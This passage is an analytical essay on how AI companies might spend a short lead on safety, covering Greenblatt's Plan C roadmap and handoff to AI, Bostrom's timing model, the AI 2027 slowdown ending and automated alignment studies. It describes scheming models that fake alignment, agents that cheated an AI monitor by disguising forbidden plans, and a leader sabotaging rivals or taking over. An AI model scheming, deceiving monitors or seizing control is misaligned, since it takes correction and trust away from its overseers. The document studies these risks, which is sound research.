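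Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects that rules only rich companies can afford to follow will protect those companies from competition.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law on frontier developers. They would have to assess risks before training a new model, accept outside tests and embedded evaluators, and observe the waiting period. Regulators could also block a model if its abilities passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei proposed no values for these thresholds. Hours later OpenAI published a plan that also supported limits, but it relied on standards agreed between companies and gave government no specific role.

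Some think both plans are far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Others doubt that Anthropic's lobbying matches its essays. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reported that a draft bill from Anthropic in October would have overridden state AI laws. Amodei, however, writes in his essay that states should be free to go further in most areas.

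According to Punto Informatico, a law is more likely under the new Congress, which has a Democratic majority, but Trump could veto it. Amodei's law would also bind only American developers. He would combine it with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote use of data centres. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

That depends on how much the precautions slow development. China lags by about five months, or 150 days. If each wait of 60 to 90 days stopped all progress, two waits would use up 120 to 180 days. The lead would actually shrink by less than that, because research could continue on older models and Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to distill.

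## Plans for spending a lead of a few months on safety

The pauses of 2026 lasted days or weeks, and most of that time went on repairs. A company that wanted to spend months making its next systems safe would have to decide when to stop, what to work on and when to continue. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, a member of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, complained that few detailed public plans existed for a world where AI could replace a top researcher by 2027. The most detailed plans since then come from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, and from the AI Futures Project.

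### Greenblatt's five plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorts possible futures by how much political will there is to prevent an AI takeover, because this largely determines the time available for safety work.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years |
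| B | The US government | One to three years |
| C | The leading AI company | Two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside the company | Almost none |
| E | Hardly anyone | None planned |

He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the other plans in between. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show how much he thinks time and political will matter. A typical lead of three or four months over the nearest rival falls towards the lower end of Plan C's range.

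Greenblatt nevertheless thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D, because a small improvement to a likely plan can be worth more than a large improvement to an unlikely one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Plan A has a 10% chance of happening and Plan C a 30% chance. Removing Plan A's entire 7% risk would lower the overall risk by 0.7 percentage points, while cutting Plan C's risk by ten points would lower it by three. By this reasoning, people inside AI companies are very important, since they would carry out both C and D.

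### The four phases of Plan C

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommended a version of Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Greenblatt co-wrote an accompanying alignment roadmap, which describes what a responsible company should do under Plan C with a lead of 1 to 12 months. He and his co-author call the roadmap a very rough draft.

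They assume that the company's leaders would slow down for several months, at great cost, to avoid an AI takeover. But they also assume that these leaders would be biased towards continuing, and would accept a large risk of takeover to improve their chances of winning. The plan has four phases:

1. **Preparation** lasts until AI makes the company's research staff about three times as productive. Until then, the systems are too weak to threaten humanity directly or to speed up safety research very much.
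2. **Mitigation and elicitation** begins when the systems become very useful but might also be scheming, meaning that they pretend to be aligned while pursuing other goals. The company restricts and monitors the systems it doesn't trust while getting as much safety work from them as it can.
3. **The pause** begins when AI could do essentially all the safety research that people do, if it were trustworthy. The company stops making its AI more capable in general and uses most of its lead to make it trustworthy.
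4. **After the handoff**, AI systems manage the development of their successors, and the company's staff no longer need an overall strategy of their own.

The pause comes late because a month of safety work should accomplish more when better AI helps. Suppose a company has a six-month lead. If it stops when AI doubles the speed of safety research, it gets 12 months' worth of work. If it waits until AI makes the research five times as fast, it gets 30 months' worth, and its researchers can study systems closer to the ones they fear.

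The systems would also be more dangerous by then, so Greenblatt and his co-author have to assume the risk on the way to this threshold is fairly low compared with the risk beyond it. If reaching the threshold added five percentage points of risk, the extra 18 months' worth of research would have to remove more than five points to be worthwhile.

Waiting could also shrink the company's lead if better AI tools speed up every developer. And AI probably won't speed up safety research as much as capability research, because safety work is more confused and its results are harder to check. In one estimate, Greenblatt calculates the safety speedup by raising the capability speedup to the power of 0.6. If AI made capability research 15 times as productive, it would make safety research only about five times as productive (15⁰·⁶ ≈ 5.1).

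The roadmap includes several exceptions to the late pause. A company should pause sooner if its restrictions on untrusted systems no longer work, or if its lead is long enough for two pauses. It should also slow down early if its security is poor and Chinese developers make progress mainly by copying it, since they would then slow down too. The company could match the pace China would manage by itself and lose almost nothing. Continuing beyond the threshold could make sense if the company needed more capable systems to finish the work and had strong evidence that its current ones were not scheming.

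### Handing control to AI

Handoff means letting AI do nearly all the work of building its successors, dealing with outside threats and making strategic decisions. Greenblatt and his co-author recommend it because AI, once capable of this work, will do it much faster than people. If people insisted on checking every step, a careless rival might overtake the project.

The company needs an AI that is honest and competent enough to make its successor more trustworthy than itself. Greenblatt calls this the "basin of good deference". Suppose the first generation has a 2% chance of going badly wrong. If every later generation had the same chance, the total risk over 20 generations would be about 33%. If each generation halved the risk, the total would be about 4%. The first system can therefore be imperfect, as long as it is good enough for errors to shrink with each generation.

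The company must rule out scheming before it can tell whether a system meets this standard, because a scheming AI would behave well in tests. Researchers could deliberately build deceptive models and practise on them, though the results might not apply to an AI that became deceptive on its own. They could also use designs that should work for reasons they already understand, such as one that keeps an AI's reasoning readable.

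Then the company would test the AI's judgement and behaviour. It might ask the AI to rediscover unpublished research, or to recommend a strategy using only what people knew in 2005. The company would train the AI on some tests and keep others back, to see whether good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar problems. It would also look for signs that an outsider had secretly made the AI loyal to someone else, because such loyalty would be disastrous after a handoff.

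The company should keep some of its lead in reserve, because AI that takes over safety work with no time left would face the same pressure to cut corners as the people it replaced. How much to keep depends on signs of scheming, which favour a longer pause, and signs that rivals are close, which favour a shorter one.

Greenblatt and his co-author expect real companies to do this badly. They think companies will make their AI more capable too quickly, but delay a formal handoff because they want people to stay involved. People would gradually become too slow to follow what the AI was doing, and the handoff would happen without anyone deciding that the AI was ready. They say that even if a company followed the roadmap, the most likely outcome would arguably be a takeover by misaligned AI, because a few months may be too short.

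### What happens to the rivals

After a successful handoff, the leader's rivals can still build something dangerous. The roadmap gives four ways this could end without a misaligned superintelligence:

- The leader's AI finds a cheap way to align much more capable systems, and everyone adopts it.
- The leader stays far enough ahead that rivals can no longer threaten it.
- Regulation stops the rivals, or makes them use expensive safety methods.
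- The leader stops them by sabotage or by taking over the world.

Which of these is possible depends largely on the safety tax, the extra time or money that safety requires. If the tax is low, even an indifferent rival may accept it, and the world could end up with many aligned systems under different owners. If it stays high, rivals in a hurry will skip the safety work, and a leader that does the work may lose its lead. The leader would then need help from governments or an act of force like Yudkowsky's pivotal act. So a good handoff can still lead to a world that many people would hate, in which one company bars or sabotages all competition.

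Another option in the roadmap, called "self immolation", is to let a rival overtake. The company stops making its AI more capable and devotes all its resources to alignment and preparing for a handoff. It then gives its methods to whoever is ahead. This would give the company much more time than its lead would, and would show governments and competitors that it meant its warnings.

One objection to standing aside is that the new leader might ignore the careful company's methods. Greenblatt and his co-author take this seriously but point out that the company has a selfish reason to believe it. Suppose the company's own AI would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, while the rival's would have a 50% chance without the company's methods and a 25% chance with them. Standing aside would then reduce the risk only if the rival were more than 80% likely to use the methods. Greenblatt and his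 co-author think chief executives will almost certainly refuse to stand aside, though they find it plausible that doing so will look like the obviously right choice in hindsight.

Another alternative to a handoff is to copy human minds into computers and have the copies supervise the AI, which resembles MIRI's hope for enhanced humans. The roadmap very tentatively estimates that this would take three to five years even with powerful AI and enormous spending, which is longer than any company with a lead of a few months could wait.

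### A safety tax that changes with capability

The safety tax, meaning the extra work needed to make AI safe, can change as AI becomes more capable. A weak system may need little more than ordinary testing. Around the level where AI can deceive its developers, each increase in capability may require months of extra work. Much more capable systems could be easier to align if trustworthy AI did most of the alignment work, or harder if old methods stopped working.

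The invented numbers below show how this affects a company with a six-month lead, if its rivals pay nothing for safety.

| Stage | Extra months for safety | Lead left if paid in full |
|---|---|---|
| AI that helps researchers | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| AI that can do most research | 3 | 2.5 |
| AI somewhat beyond human ability | 5 | None, and 2.5 months short |
| AI far beyond human ability | 1 | None, and 3.5 months short |

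The company in this example has more than enough lead for the safety work at the last stage alone, but its lead runs out at the third stage. It should therefore spend little of its lead at the first stage, unless work done there also reduces the time needed later. Safety work shortens the lead only if it delays the company more than its rivals. If the company could persuade its nearest rival to spend four months on safety at the third stage, it could finish all four stages half a month ahead.

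Nobody knows whether the real tax peaks like this, or where. If the tax keeps rising with capability, a single pause will never be enough, and a leader will eventually need either an agreement or a large and growing advantage. A late pause makes the most sense if there is one difficult stage and the company can recognise it when it arrives.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also favours a late pause, but for a different reason. He considers only the interests of people alive today. Superintelligence might cure the ageing and disease that will otherwise kill them, so more people could die with each year of delay. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

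One simple model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, if it doesn't kill everyone. Launching superintelligence would then raise life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below about 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. But this compares launching now only with never launching. If safety work keeps lowering the risk, it may be better to wait.

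Bostrom finds the best time to launch by balancing the fall in risk against the deaths during the delay. Let p₀ be the chance of catastrophe at the start, and let r be the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The best delay is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching at once. The formula gives these delays:

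| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The best launch delay is longest when safety work progresses at a moderate pace, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress means the work is soon finished. If the risk halves each year, the best time to launch is when it has fallen to about 3.4%, whatever it was at the start.

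Every delay in the table is longer than a typical lead of three or four months. So if waiting is worthwhile at all in this model, a leader with a typical lead would do best to spend all of it, unless it needed to keep some in reserve. This makes Bostrom's argument a much stronger objection to decades of delay than to spending a lead. This simple version of the model values every year of life equally. Bostrom's more elaborate versions discount future years, which usually lengthens the optimal delay, and assume that life is better after superintelligence, which usually shortens it.

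Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a constant rate. He expects a "safety windfall" when the first system capable of becoming superintelligent exists, because researchers can then study that system and use it to help them. Progress might be very rapid for weeks or months, stay fast for about a year, and then slow as the easier problems run out. He summarises his strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that it can be worth speeding up AI development to reach this period sooner and then slowing down to make use of it.

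This advice is risky for a company in a race. Speeding up may make rivals speed up, as it does in several models of AI races, and a company that arrives sooner but without a lead will have no time for the pause. Bostrom accepts that there is less scope to use up a lead in a very competitive environment.

He also thinks a company should decide when to launch partly based on test results, instead of fixing a date in advance. In his model, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time. Such tests quickly expose a very risky system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. If the risk stayed constant, a system with a 20% risk would pass five tests in a row about 33% of the time, and one with a 10% risk would do so about 59% of the time. A company that ran out of time after five passes would therefore still be quite unsure how risky its system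 was.

Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, and his results depend on that choice. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the risk from superintelligence against other threats to humanity. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would no longer improve the odds by more than a year of exposure to those other threats would worsen them. If other threats had a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, waiting would be worthwhile as long as a year's work raised the chance of success by more than about 0.1%. This could justify a much longer delay than a death rate of one in 40 would.

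Even so, Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble. He also warned that selfish people who value their own survival should accept bigger risks than humanity as a whole should. Better safety methods might therefore lead such people to launch sooner, much as the companies in Gan's model speed up when safety research improves.

The simplest version of Bostrom's model also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. By that reasoning, killing 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would be justified if the survivors gained slightly more life than the others lost. Most people would find that monstrous. Häggström's *Full speed ahead* rejects the whole paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. The paper does advise hurrying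 towards AGI, but it also advises pausing afterwards, which fits his description less well.

### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, slowing down to work on alignment. OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months. By September 2027, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 51*, it has 300,000 copies of a superhuman researcher called Agent-4, which make a year of algorithmic progress every week. At that pace, a three-month lead would allow about 13 years of such progress.

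In TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025), the company OpenBrain discovers that its AI system Agent-4 is working against it, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company continues, and people lose control. In the other, it slows down. The US government brings more computing power together under the project, outside researchers join the alignment team, and OpenBrain returns to designs whose reasoning people can read.

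In *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, OpenBrain first builds Safer-1, an AI that isn't aligned but thinks in plain English, so people can see what it is doing. AI does most of the thinking and all the programming. People read the results and argue about which to trust, because they don't fully trust the AI. The strategy assumes that hundreds of leading human researchers would need many years to do the same work without AI.

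This resembles Plan C's pause, but OpenBrain also has the government's help, which makes the scenario closer to Plan B. The slowdown succeeds because the story was written that way, so it is not evidence that a real one would succeed. The story also ends with a committee of company leaders and officials controlling a superintelligence, which many people would consider a bad outcome even if the committee behaved well.

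While discussing whether researchers might solve alignment in three years instead of 14, a commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* recalled that Agent-4 needs only about two months to align its successor with itself. But Agent-4 only has to make another AI share its goals, while people would first have to find out whether they could trust the AI doing the work.

### Kokotajlo's case for a decade

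Kokotajlo thinks three months is far too short to solve alignment, even with expert AI help. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, he says it would probably take more than a year. If people did the research without AI, he thinks even ten years would probably not be enough.

His main reason is that developers may be unable to see the most dangerous failures. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could see what had gone wrong and fix it. But a more capable AI that knew it was misaligned might hide this until nobody could stop it, so its developers would get no warning to learn from.

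He also expects delays to add up. Developers may change how they build AI several times before they reach superintelligence, and each new method could require several large training runs. If they had to stop and redo a run four times, at three months each, that alone would take a year. Some safety measures will always take extra time or money, as seat belts and airbags do.

Kokotajlo is more hopeful about what people could do in a decade. If they spent it building AI that was honest, as good at research as human experts and 100 times as fast, a billion copies might solve the rest of the problem in a few years. Under *AI 2040*, the world would stop AI development at roughly this level in the mid-2030s and stay there indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

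Under one plan, the United States and China would ban rapid intelligence explosions and make companies publish how they train their AI. Other companies and countries would be allowed to catch up, so the leader would give up its lead rather than use it. The two governments would also arrange to destroy any computing power built after the agreement if the agreement collapsed. Each might hold switches that could disable the other's new data centres, or the data centres might be in third countries, where destroying them would be less likely to start a war. Without such an arrangement, a new race could start with ten or even 100 times as much computing power as before.

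About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips by looking for huge data centres and tracing customer records. Kokotajlo thinks a secret project using the rest could not keep up with the public ones.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues give something like their plan a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%. The chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe is therefore about 4% to 17%. He calls the plan playing Russian roulette with everyone, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

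### Replies to Kokotajlo

Some researchers think alignment may be easier than this. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog proposes auditing an AI several times during training, using different methods. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, the developers look for the cause, return to an earlier version and try again. If the same problems keep coming back, they change their plan and explain why alignment looks difficult. *Giving AIs safe motivations* is also more hopeful, because it divides alignment into separate problems and offers some idea of how to solve each.

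If each attempt takes three weeks, a three-month lead allows about four, so this approach could fit within a short lead. But its success depends heavily on the audits. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of producing an aligned AI, all aligned AIs pass the audits, and the audits miss one in five misaligned ones. Each attempt then has a 14% chance of producing a misaligned AI that passes, so about a third of the AIs that pass would be misaligned, however many attempts the company had time for. A longer pause would reduce this share only if the company used it to improve the audits, and it is hard to know whether an audit works on an AI that is trying to deceive its auditors.

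Others think Kokotajlo underestimates the harm of delay. Bostrom counts about 170,000 deaths a day, which adds up to roughly 620 million over ten years. If superintelligence could have prevented those deaths, a ten-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by nearly eight percentage points to offset them, counting only people alive today. A six-month delay would need to lower it by only about 0.4 points. These comparisons are rough, because medical treatments would take time to reach everyone. A reader of Astral Codex Ten similarly objected that the plan would postpone useful inventions for no reason if AI's ability to improve itself stalled anyway.

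Bostrom also worries that a long international pause could become permanent, require a level of surveillance that led towards a totalitarian world government, or push research into secret projects or countries that refused to join. He finds it relatively attractive for a leader to spend its own lead on a pause, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. Kokotajlo would see that automatic end as the main weakness, since it would come whether or not the AI was safe.

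The plan also faces political objections. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that politicians would link the danger of AI to relations with China. The reader thought the US government would be more likely to take over the AI companies, especially if it came to believe in superintelligence. A takeover could give the government more power to slow AI development, but whoever was president would decide whether to use it.

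Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should start by regulating its own companies and then invite China to match the rules. He expects a slowdown in the United States to slow China as well, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress. For example, he suggests requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research.

A company following Plan C could also use its lead to make a longer pause possible. The roadmap recommends having AI design better tools for checking whether countries obey an agreement, and producing demonstrations to convince governments of the danger. If the company caught its own AI scheming, it should publish the evidence and keep records good enough to persuade suspicious rivals. Greenblatt and his co-author warn that governments might still fail to agree, and that the company might have to keep using AI it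 believed was plotting against it.

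## Whether automated research can make a short lead long enough

A plan to solve alignment during a pause of a few months depends on AI doing safety research much faster than people can. Karnofsky estimates that thousands or even millions of person-years of work might be available, but it is harder to say how much this extra labour would speed up alignment research.

OpenAI adopted a plan of this kind in July 2023, when it set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to solve alignment for superintelligence within four years. The team wanted to build an AI researcher of roughly human ability and then run many copies of it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained that the team had struggled to get enough computing power. He moved to Anthropic, where he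 contributed to *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. In that study, AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

### Ten known failures

In a later, larger test in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*).

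| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Agrees with a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
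| Hallucination | Makes claims that a supplied source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, starting from a survey of earlier research that four other agents had compiled. Each agent chose a training method, wrote a short paper describing it and submitted its code to an AI monitor. The monitor rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. All five agents could see the scores and reuse each other's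 code.

A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. If a model behaved well 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the method had closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of their scores on three to five tests, which rewards improvement on all of them. Closing 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another would count as 30%, not 50%. A clear loss of ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions disqualified a method.

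For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved behaviour on a test that the agents had never seen. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in longer simulated conversations. When agents worked on a single test, their methods did not carry over to others, so they needed several.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human researchers on seven of the failures. The researchers had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen's team then implemented and scored. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. On three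 of the seven failures, no human idea improved safety without failing the capability check. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

The study acknowledges that this isn't a direct comparison. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure. Picking the best of so many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. If all 150 methods were equally good and a typical error in the score was two points, the top one would appear about five points too good. Luck of this size is too small to explain the result on deception, but the chance to learn from failed attempts might explain it. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and better resources, might also have produced stronger ideas.

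The study first appeared under the title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title is more accurate because people had already identified all ten problems and built tests for them.

Another experiment is closer to what a leading company would need. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. The resulting model scored 65% on a safety audit covering the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the model's score on that same audit, so the result may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere. Chen and colleagues don't claim that the model was nearly as well aligned overall as the released version.

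### Questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result with the same model, Opus 4.8. Agents received the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, one about controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model's data has changed. Each agent had six days, chips for its experiments and $3,000 worth of AI use. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers from one to six, giving one a two and the other a one, both clear rejections.

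The agents did the engineering with very little help. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled those of the original researchers. But they abandoned their more ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Their own AI reviewer rejected every draft, often for reasons the human experts later gave, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in similar ways.

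Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew an AI had done the work and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the study's leaders were known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent, which they disclosed. Stronger models have appeared since and may have better judgement. But because both studies used Opus 4.8, the difference between their results probably comes mostly from the tasks. Chen's agents received a score after each attempt, while Kirgis's had to decide for themselves whether an idea was working.

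### What six months would be worth

Alignment research includes both kinds of task, so AI may speed up one part of it enormously and another part hardly at all. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by:

1/((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, a project that used to take a year would take 0.28 years (0.2 for the unchanged part and 0.08 for the rest), or about 3.6 times as fast. The table shows how many months of work at the old pace would fit into a six-month lead.

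| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 80% | 21 months | 29 months | 30 months |
| 95% | 41 months | 101 months | 120 months |

If half the work still depends on people, even infinitely fast AI can only double the value of the lead, a limit engineers call Amdahl's law. Millions of extra person-years of AI work would make little difference, because the half that depends on people would take up nearly all of the time. Anthropic has already run into this problem, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, the time people needed to review it became the constraint.

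The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. They may not, because cheap AI labour makes it sensible to try 150 methods where a human team would have tried five. It also assumes that the faster work is as good as the slower work it replaces.

Nobody has measured f or s for safety research, but the leading developers have published figures for AI research in general. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led a task if it completed most of it from a general instruction while a person supervised. It was not fully autonomous in any part of the work. If AI made only that 26% ten times as fast, a six-month lead would be long enough for research that would otherwise take just under eight months. AI led or collaborated on more than 90% of the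 work. If it doubled the speed of 90%, the same lead would be long enough for about 11 months of research.

In August, AI agents at OpenAI ran for a total of 3.1 working days for every day a human researcher worked, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). People still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and researchers used agents very little for high-level planning. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main limit on progress.

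None of these figures directly measures how much faster research has become. Staff surveys may not help much either. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and found it provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. In September Anthropic had seen no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, though by late November METR estimated that pace at about twice the earlier one.

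Greenblatt's conversion suggests that if AI doubled the speed of capability research, safety research would go about 1.5 times as fast. A six-month lead would then allow as much safety research as nine months at the original speed, and a more typical lead of three or four months would allow as much as about five. Kokotajlo thinks alignment would probably take more than a year even with expert AI help, so in his view present systems would not make such leads long enough. The case for a short pause therefore depends on AI that is much better at research than the systems of 2026.

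### Work that is hard to check

Better AI might still produce safety research that nobody can judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could cause a disaster even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone. Researchers who know they have not found an alignment method can at least refuse to continue. The greater danger is that the AI produces a convincing but mistaken argument that its successor is safe, and neither people nor other AI systems notice the mistake.

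More research doesn't necessarily make a conclusion about safety more reliable. Suppose AI researchers produce five arguments that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, all five will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. If all five rest on the same assumption, they could all be wrong 20% of the time, even though five arguments look much more reassuring than one.

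A possible reply is to begin with work that people can check. *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests using AI to run a huge number of experiments on evaluation methods, such as ways to supervise AI, predict how training generalises and detect scheming. Researchers could then use the improved methods to judge work that is harder to measure. Kirgis's experiment gives this some support, because the AI reviewers found many of the faults that human experts found. But both papers they reviewed were bad, so the experiment can't show whether they would have recognised a good one.

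This approach may also take longer than a short lead allows. Harder failures may appear only after an AI has worked on something for days. If each of Chen's 150 tests had taken three days, five agents would have needed 90 days to finish them, about as long as a typical lead. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest training AI to predict which experiments will succeed, so that a company runs only the most promising ones.

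### Researchers that may be misaligned

An AI that wanted its successors to share its own goals could deliberately do bad safety research. Nobody has shown that current systems do this, but they do cheat. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating on 39 of the 1,601 methods they proposed. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by luck. In others, it imitated the format of a test or disguised a forbidden plan so that the monitor would approve it. None of this affected the methods that the study reported. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the count excludes any cheating the monitor missed.

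A company that relied on automated research would have far more to watch. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on its main internal platform in August. Software checks every action before an agent carries it out, and that month it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 20,000 in total. A second system flags around 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and Mint reports that this review passes about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people. Agents that behave well alone may also behave worse together. Anthropic found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

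Defenders of automation can answer that useful work doesn't require a fully trustworthy AI. If a task has a reliable score, an agent that deliberately does poor work will score poorly. A company can give the most sensitive work to a weaker model that it has better reason to trust, and Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 suggests that a weaker model can help align a stronger one. These answers are good for tasks like the ten in Chen's study, but much less reassuring for research without a score, where sabotage could look like an honest mistake.

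### Computing power

Safety research also competes for chips with capability research and paying customers. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, and the share was 12% for research done by AI. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* calls these figures conservative, because work that helped safety and capabilities equally was counted as capability work. Both are still well below the 20% OpenAI once promised, although the two companies were not measuring quite the same thing.

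Some safety research needs little computing power. Training with 150 methods, at 30 minutes each, takes about 75 hours on a single chip, not counting the computing power the agents use. Experiments on the most capable models would need far more. But a company that had paused capability research would have chips to spare. If it raised safety research's share of its computing power from 6% to 60%, safety researchers would have ten times as much as before.

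A company that paused its most advanced model would have to make sure the chips went to safety work. In August, stricter security rules reduced the chips OpenAI used for one kind of training on its Astra-class models by 59% in a week, but increased work on other models made up for about 85% of the reduction. A company that paused only its top model could easily end up improving the next one down in the same way.

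### Rivals with the same tools

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the question of whether AI can help alignment researchers as much as it already helps people build new models. If it can't, automation may reduce how much safety research a leader can do before a rival catches up. Suppose a rival would need six months to catch up at today's pace, and AI then makes everyone's capability research ten times as fast. The rival would now catch up in about 18 days. By Greenblatt's conversion, safety research would be only four times as fast, so the leader could do about 2.4 months' worth of it in that time, compared with six months' worth without automation.

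If the leader alone had the faster AI and used it for safety, the same lead would allow about 24 months' worth of work. A company that sells its models can't easily keep the faster AI to itself, but Anthropic has tried a compromise by limiting Claude Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, according to Kirgis and colleagues. The limit kept them from testing Anthropic's strongest model, and it could also prevent outside safety researchers from using the model.

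## Using advanced AI to work out what a good future is

If the leading project's safety research succeeds and its AI reliably does what its developers ask, someone still has to decide what to ask for. Magma, the company in Karnofsky's scenario, reaches this point in its third phase, when the main dangers come from how people use AI that obeys them. AI might help with this decision, either by working out what humanity should aim for or by helping people work it out themselves.

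### What safety leaves undecided

Much could still be at stake even if humanity avoids catastrophe. MacAskill distinguishes Surviving (the chance of avoiding catastrophe) from Flourishing (how good the future is if humanity does avoid it). With his figures of 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, removing every risk of catastrophe would raise the expected value of the future from 0.08 to 0.10, while doubling Flourishing would raise it to 0.16. He points out that raising Flourishing from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

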